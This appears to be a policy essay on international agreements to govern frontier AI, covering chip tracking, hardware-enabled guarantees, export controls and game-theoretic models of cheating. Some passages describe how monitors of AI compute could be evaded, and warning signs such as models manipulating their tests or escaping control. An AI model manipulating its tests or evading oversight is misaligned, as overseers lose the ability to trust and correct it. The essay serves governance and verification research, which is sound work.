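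China has not opposed common institutions in general. It signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Paris, accepted the UN panel, and offered to host an organisation. But it did not join the Seoul statement, the Nordic call or the Paris Call. Nothing it has accepted would let foreigners inspect its developers, and it might stop supporting international bodies if such inspections were proposed.

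Argentina is closest to refusing any binding rule, at least before AI has caused harm. The European Union is at the other extreme and has its own binding AI law. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that this law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. If she is right, the Union needs a treaty mainly to cover developers who never sell in its market.

The countries behind the Nordic call have been cautious too. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing but did not promise to require it themselves. They could already agree to ban untested models from their markets without American or Chinese consent, much as Trager and colleagues proposed. Perhaps they fear losing access to the best models, or want to give the UN a chance first. Either way, signing the call is weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome obligation.

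### Could these promises become law?

Non-binding texts have been the basis for treaties before. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in 1963, and states put most of them into the Outer Space Treaty four years later. The IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments drew on them to draft a binding convention, which they adopted that September. The United States and the Soviet Union supported both treaties. The two leading powers in frontier AI have no comparable agreement beyond the incident channel.

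Incident reporting is therefore the most promising candidate. It appears in the Nordic call, the Paris Call and the plan for the Manchester Compact, and the American and Chinese governments have accepted a version of it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested in October that interested countries start with a pilot scheme and also share near misses, as airlines do. About 400 scientists went further that month and asked for an international body to keep a registry of serious incidents and set standards for containing models. A registry would make patterns easier to spot, but governments could begin by sending reports to one another.

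Still, a more formal text is not necessarily binding. Norway and Britain signed a non-binding statement on AI cooperation on 12 November and hope to follow it with a memorandum of understanding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Britain does not normally treat such a memorandum as a treaty.

Domestic law may be a faster route. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. This made part of what companies had volunteered to do in Seoul a legal duty. Other legislatures could do the same without an international agreement.

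Custom is less promising. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a new custom needs widespread practice that includes the states it specially affects, which for frontier AI must include the United States and China. Company audits don't count as state practice unless governments require or adopt them, and a government that calls its commitment voluntary is hardly acting in the belief that the law requires it. A state can also avoid being bound by a custom if it consistently objects while the custom is forming. The United States has a long record of objections, but most are to central control and would not clearly cover a simple duty to warn.

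Part of that duty may exist already. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania was responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. The court relied on the general principle that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. Under the same principle, a government that knows an AI agent in one of its data centres is attacking a foreign hospital might have to warn the hospital's government, regardless of which agreements it has refused to sign. But governments disagree about how far the principle applies to computer networks.

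## Whether a decentralised frontier AI agreement can hold

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computation that any developer may use to train a model. Neither government has proposed this, but researchers have studied such a cap more closely than any other limit on frontier AI. The two governments could set up a common body to run the agreement, or they could run it themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles.

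### Agreeing when to stop

Two governments can write a cap on computation by themselves, but developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability, so the governments would have to tighten the cap regularly. They could renegotiate it each time or agree in advance on what would trigger stricter limits. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), favours agreeing on triggers in advance. Wagman doesn't expect the two countries to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help somebody cause a biological disaster, so they could agree on early warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when they appear.

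The signs might include a rapid rise in automated AI research, cleverer attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or a sudden jump in the use of chips. Agreeing on the signs early would save governments from bargaining in a crisis, but they could still disagree about whether one had appeared. A government that was ahead would have a motive to overlook a rise in automated research. A jump in the use of chips is probably the easiest sign to verify, because chips are physical and countable.

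### Counting chips and checking their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes verifying a cap by finding out where the chips are and then checking that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Alternatively, a server in a known place could check a chip's location by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

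Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

Checking what the chips do is harder. Under a cap, most of them would lawfully go on running existing models (inference), and a cheater would disguise training as inference. An agreement could require each data centre to log all its work and let a verifier re-run some of the logged jobs to check the log. If a site has 10,000 chips and the log accounts for 98 per cent of their time, the unexplained remainder equals only 200 chips working full time. But the verifier needs computers that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, and nobody has built these yet.

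Inspectors could also allow fast links within groups of 128 chips but only slow links between groups. This would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) casts doubt on how long this would work, because startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the limits would probably slow a cheater for now.

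Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that a state has described its declared projects accurately and that it has no undeclared ones, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six methods. In its full form, each could confirm both points on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

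| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Governments may distrust the supplier and have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Verifiers compare a site's measured activity with its declared work | Analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
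| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

None of these methods strictly needs a world agency. Each government already runs its own spies, and the two could jointly vet taps and sensors. The technical methods need years of development, so an early agreement would rely mainly on inspections and people. Relying on people could favour China, since an American engineer who reported a violation would probably face less danger than a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own states, but a foreign government can do little for a whistleblower imprisoned in China.

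### What monitors could miss

A government that wanted to slow AI training quickly would have to work with the chips already in data centres. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three methods, at least one of which would have to work before anyone could be confident that chips supposedly doing inference were not secretly training. The first is to account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation. The second is for operators to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run keeps losing its progress. The third is for verifiers to recompute the chips' outputs closely enough to cut the capacity for hidden data to below 0.01 per cent. Nobody is known to have demonstrated any of these, so it is unclear whether a hurried agreement could rely on them.

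Research is even harder to monitor than training. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a state could develop better training methods in a small secret cluster and then use them in a larger run elsewhere. AI systems can now do some of that research themselves, and running them takes relatively few chips. Monitors could therefore verify a ban on such research with high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

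Secret improvements in training methods also weaken a cap on computation. A government that had found a more efficient way to train could obey the cap in every data centre that inspectors visited and still build a much better model than its rival.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Rivals would ideally let a neutral inspector see everything and report only whether they were complying, but they would struggle to find one they all trusted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such an inspector into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a small second processor that could read all the chip's inputs and outputs. If somebody tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

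In the verification-only form, the second processor signs statements about the chip's work. It could certify that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Other governments would still have to decide what to do if a statement was missing or showed a violation.

In the rule-enforcing form, the processor blocks violations itself. It could halt a training run that exceeded the cap, or operate only with a licence that several states had to renew. It could also require an approved software update, for example every three months, and stop working until the owner installed it. This removes the delay between breach and response, because the forbidden run never finishes.

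But somebody has to write the device's rules, and whoever controls the updates might be able to shut down another country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should hold this power, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A quorum that held it would be a central authority for both making and enforcing rules, even if it had no staff or headquarters. In one respect it would be stronger than the UN Security Council, which needs governments to carry out its sanctions.

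Even the verification-only form needs some common organisation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that an international body or forum would eventually have to agree on a design, oversee production, keep a registry, and decide which chips count. Their main worry is a hidden weakness that lets one country fool the others. (People have long suspected the American National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards.)

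Blocs that didn't trust each other could reduce this risk if each made its own security processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Each major state could also send its own staff to watch the factories, with or without a common inspectorate.

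Aarne and Petrie would test about one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If a cheater slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls below 10 per cent. Those odds might be tolerable for enforcing a cap on training, since a large secret run needs many chips, but they are more worrying for preventing the theft of a model, which might require only one compromised device.

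Timing is also a problem. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. More secure versions would need new chips, which would take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones.

### Controlling the chip factories

States could also enforce a cap by controlling who gets chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) shows that they would need to watch only a few companies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, adds that Japanese firms dominate silicon wafers and the inspection equipment that advanced lithography depends on. A secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would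 have to be so large and complex.

Three Berkeley professors describe a more ambitious plan in Mint, based on a 2026 report they wrote with other researchers. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with the model built into the circuits. As the new chips spread, governments would retire the old ones. People could keep using AI, and scientists could do declared research with training chips at internationally governed sites.

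The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. They say an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's frontier models. Suppose this takes 300,000 chips today and the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After four years, about 3,700 chips would be enough, and after ten years, five. A pause would probably slow these gains, because researchers find better methods partly by training models. Still, if efficiency improved at even half that speed, a pause that was easy to verify at first would become much harder to verify within a decade.

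Existing chips are another difficulty. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those companies have already sold. The Berkeley professors agree that a pause might fail without a thorough census of chips. They also warn that a pause could turn today's leading developers into privileged monopolists.

Governments could run these controls themselves. The Netherlands, for example, can refuse an export licence without asking a world agency. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that when the United States tightened its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced phone chips for Huawei within a year. This is good evidence that export controls push an unwilling country to build its own industry, but weaker evidence against a pause that China had joined, since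 inspectors could then watch Chinese factories too. If China later left, however, it would depend less on foreign suppliers than it once did.

### When a cheater might win for good

The earlier model of a self-enforcing agreement assumed that once one state discovers the other's cheating, both go back to competing on equal terms. That may not be true of AI, because a government that secretly trained a much stronger AI model might use it to speed up its own research and stay ahead, so that retaliation would come too late.

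As before, each state gets R per period while both keep the limit, a lone cheater gets T, and each gets P after the agreement collapses. Cheating lasts k periods before anyone responds, and d is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Now suppose that by then the cheater has a chance q of having gained a lasting lead, worth W in every later period. Otherwise it gets P. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if:

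> R ≥ (1 − dᵏ)T + dᵏ[qW + (1 − q)P]

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, W = 10 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.76 + 7.29q if the other state responds after two periods, so restraint holds only if q is below about 17 per cent. If it responds after four periods, q must be below about 11 per cent. If a lasting lead were impossible, the government would keep the agreement in both cases.

A slower response also gives the cheater more time to gain a lasting lead. If each period of secret training has a 5 per cent chance of producing one, the cheater's chance is about 10 per cent after two periods and 19 per cent after four. Restraint then holds if the response takes two periods but fails if it takes four.

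These numbers apply only if winning is safe. Suppose the winner has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth −20 per period. The value of a lead then falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, which equals P, so the extra temptation disappears. Because the ordinary temptation remains, this government would still cheat if it expected to go undetected for seven periods or more.

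All the payoffs are invented, but the example shows how much an agreement's stability depends on what governments believe. A government that dismisses the risk of losing control will want to cheat, however large the risk really is. Convincing evidence of the danger could therefore stabilise an agreement as much as better monitoring, and a scientific panel can provide it without having power over anyone.

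States could also make a lead harder to win. *AI Breakout Time* takes its approach from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's equipment and uranium so that it would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement could limit or disperse chips so that a forbidden training run took longer than the other states needed to notice and respond. In the model, this keeps q close to zero.

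Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests reducing the value of a lead instead. Governments and companies would publicly declare that nobody should profit from breaking an agreement on AI. A future superintelligence that shared human values would know this and might refuse to reward the cheaters who built it, or might even punish them. But a cheater would presumably try to build an AI that was loyal to its makers. Manheim answers that such an AI would be untrustworthy, and that building it would defeat its makers' purpose. That may be right, but a government willing to risk cheating might also risk building an AI it couldn't trust.

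### Disputes over the evidence

Monitors will sometimes mistake lawful inference for training. If the agreement ends permanently at the first alarm, these mistakes make keeping to the limit less valuable. With the same payoffs, keeping to it is worth 30 in total when there are no false alarms, but about 24 if an honest state faces a 5 per cent chance of one each period. Cheating then becomes relatively more attractive, and the highest q at which restraint holds with a two-period delay falls from 17 per cent to under 9 per cent.

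The parties therefore need a way to discuss ambiguous evidence before they retaliate. The dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk lasted six years, and a dispute over AI training would have to end much sooner.

A small panel of engineers, chosen for each case and given a few weeks to report, would probably help more than a permanent court. It would pass Raz's test of authority if it read the logs more accurately than the two governments would. Baker and colleagues point out that the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself. That could make some cases easier to judge, because it is simpler to show that a data centre turned inspectors away than to work out what its chips were doing.

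### Whether anyone can verify a pact with China

In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile newsletter article, replies that such a pact would slow only the United States, because China would not keep its word. It argues that satellites can't show how advanced a Chinese model is, and that no inspectors could check companies across a huge country with an authoritarian government.

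This is a strong objection to a pact without inspections, but it doesn't show that inspections would fail. American inspectors counted missiles inside the Soviet Union, which was also large and authoritarian. Satellites can find the biggest data centres, though they can't show what those centres are computing. But anyone proposing a pact has to explain why China would start accepting foreign inspectors.

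The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that there is a deeper obstacle, which is that the two countries are racing because they want fundamentally different world orders and AI is a means to shape the world order. But Washington and Moscow limited their weapons even though they also wanted different world orders.

In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side wants to slow down first. But Lee also thinks the Chinese government cares about its own stability as much as about catching up. It would have strong reasons to impose controls if AI started hacking state institutions or spreading disorder. If so, slowing its own developers would serve the Chinese government's interests as well as those of the United States.

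Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible but thinks the critics ask for too much, because governments need only make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side does better by complying. In an earlier Fortune article (2026), Wagman argued that finance is a better model for this than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

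Wagman is right that an agreement doesn't require trust, and the repeated game supports this. But in that game, a modest chance of a lasting lead can be enough to break an agreement, so monitoring would have to be fast. The comparison with finance is less helpful for the two countries that matter most, because both are probably strong enough to resist the kind of pressure the FATF uses.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs a pact. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy, so the United States could restrain its own companies and probably lose only part of its lead. Lee reports that the best American model led by just 2.7 per cent on performance in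 March 2026, but a small gap in test scores can take months to close. ChinaTalk's argument is a good answer to the claim that any American restraint hands China the lead, but it doesn't offer a way to stop China from eventually building something dangerous.

### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 plan to certify countries, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, as the G7 created the FATF with one short paragraph.

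The members would agree on standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. As in the 2023 plan, the body would certify countries, and members could restrict trade with those that did not meet the standards. The restrictions could cover memory, lithography machines and cloud computing as well as chips. Certified countries might get better access to advanced models.

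The body would gather information without sending inspectors to companies. Trager points out that it could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents. To learn what companies actually do, it could collect information from the firms that supply them with computing power and from developers that agree to share it directly.

This arrangement divides the four tasks sensibly for governments that won't accept a treaty. A common body would make the standards and judge countries, while members would do most of the checking and all the enforcement. But it is much easier to verify that a country has passed a law than that companies follow it. The FATF has the same problem with money laundering. Banks are also usually separate from the customers they report on, whereas a company like Google trains frontier models in its own data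 centres.

The essay proposes giving the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, according to a Bulgarian summary, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Both would still have to follow the standards. They would get the seats because they have over four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI. But if the core group also decided on certificates, each country could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has the same weakness.

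Trager thinks the body would be worthwhile even if neither the United States nor China joined at first. Their companies would want to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf, and both countries need parts and materials from members. According to the essay, though, the scheme couldn't stop a secret government programme without chip tracking and on-site inspections. A global registry of computing power could be added later as a step towards both.

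The proposal is therefore more promising for commercial AI than for the cap imagined here. It could make careless companies in dozens of countries more careful, but it would do little to reassure Washington and Beijing if they feared each other's military projects.

### Leaving the agreement

Governments will be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. Finke works through a case in which the NATO countries and China cap the computation used for training. A few states outside the agreement have some ability to build frontier AI, though much less than the members. The members can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly out of fear for their reputations.

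Finke recommends that the agreement last five years and that a member be able to leave earlier, in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if members had to wait longer before leaving, the outsider could catch up while the agreement still bound them. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in one comparison required more than four months' notice.

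However, if China gave notice because it wanted to race, the short notice period would give the United States only four months to prepare. That is still better than discovering a secret programme, but China could collect chips and plan a large training run before giving notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

Although the members would apply these rules themselves, Finke would still found a new organisation at the start to propose the conditions for raising the cap. Nobody can yet say what would make frontier development safe enough. A simple test, such as a few years without serious AI accidents, would be easy to apply but might show only that the cap was working. Better tests would cover the risks of AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and experts would need time to work them out. Finke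 would set limits first and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later, unlike the 1985 ozone convention, which postponed the limits themselves.

The organisation would only make proposals, and the members would have to agree to them. Finke gives members the final say because some will worry about AI much more than others and none will want outside experts to overrule them. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This respects their sovereignty but weakens the limits, because a government that wanted to race could refuse every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. Developers who expected the cap to lapse would also spend the last year preparing for that.

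### States outside the agreement

A treaty can't bind countries that stay out, but its members can put them at a disadvantage by refusing to sell them chips, as parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. This works only if the countries that supply the chips are members. Finke's group of NATO and China includes the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based, but it leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. An agreement without those three could cap training in most of the world's data centres while outsiders went on buying new chips.

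Members can also restrict what outsiders sell to them. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before deployment and independent audits. The outsiders might then be the United States and China, whose companies would have to meet these conditions to keep their customers in those markets. However, market access gives members little influence over models that a company or government keeps for its own use, which could include the most dangerous ones.

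If trade pressure failed, the agreement's members could ask the Security Council to order every country in the UN to pass laws against uncontrolled frontier AI, as it did for weapons of mass destruction in 2004. Such a resolution would bind even countries that had refused to join the agreement.

In Finke's scenario, four of the five permanent members would belong to the agreement. Russia would not, and it could veto the resolution, perhaps to protect its own programme or to get something in return. If Russia agreed, a country like India could fairly complain that the leading AI powers had stopped the race while they were ahead. Those powers would have a better answer if they offered access to their models, which they could still do under a cap on training.

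The Council would be much less useful against the agreement's most powerful members. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions. The United States or China could therefore break the cap and veto any sanctions against it. The other members would have to respond themselves, for example by withholding chips or resuming their own training.
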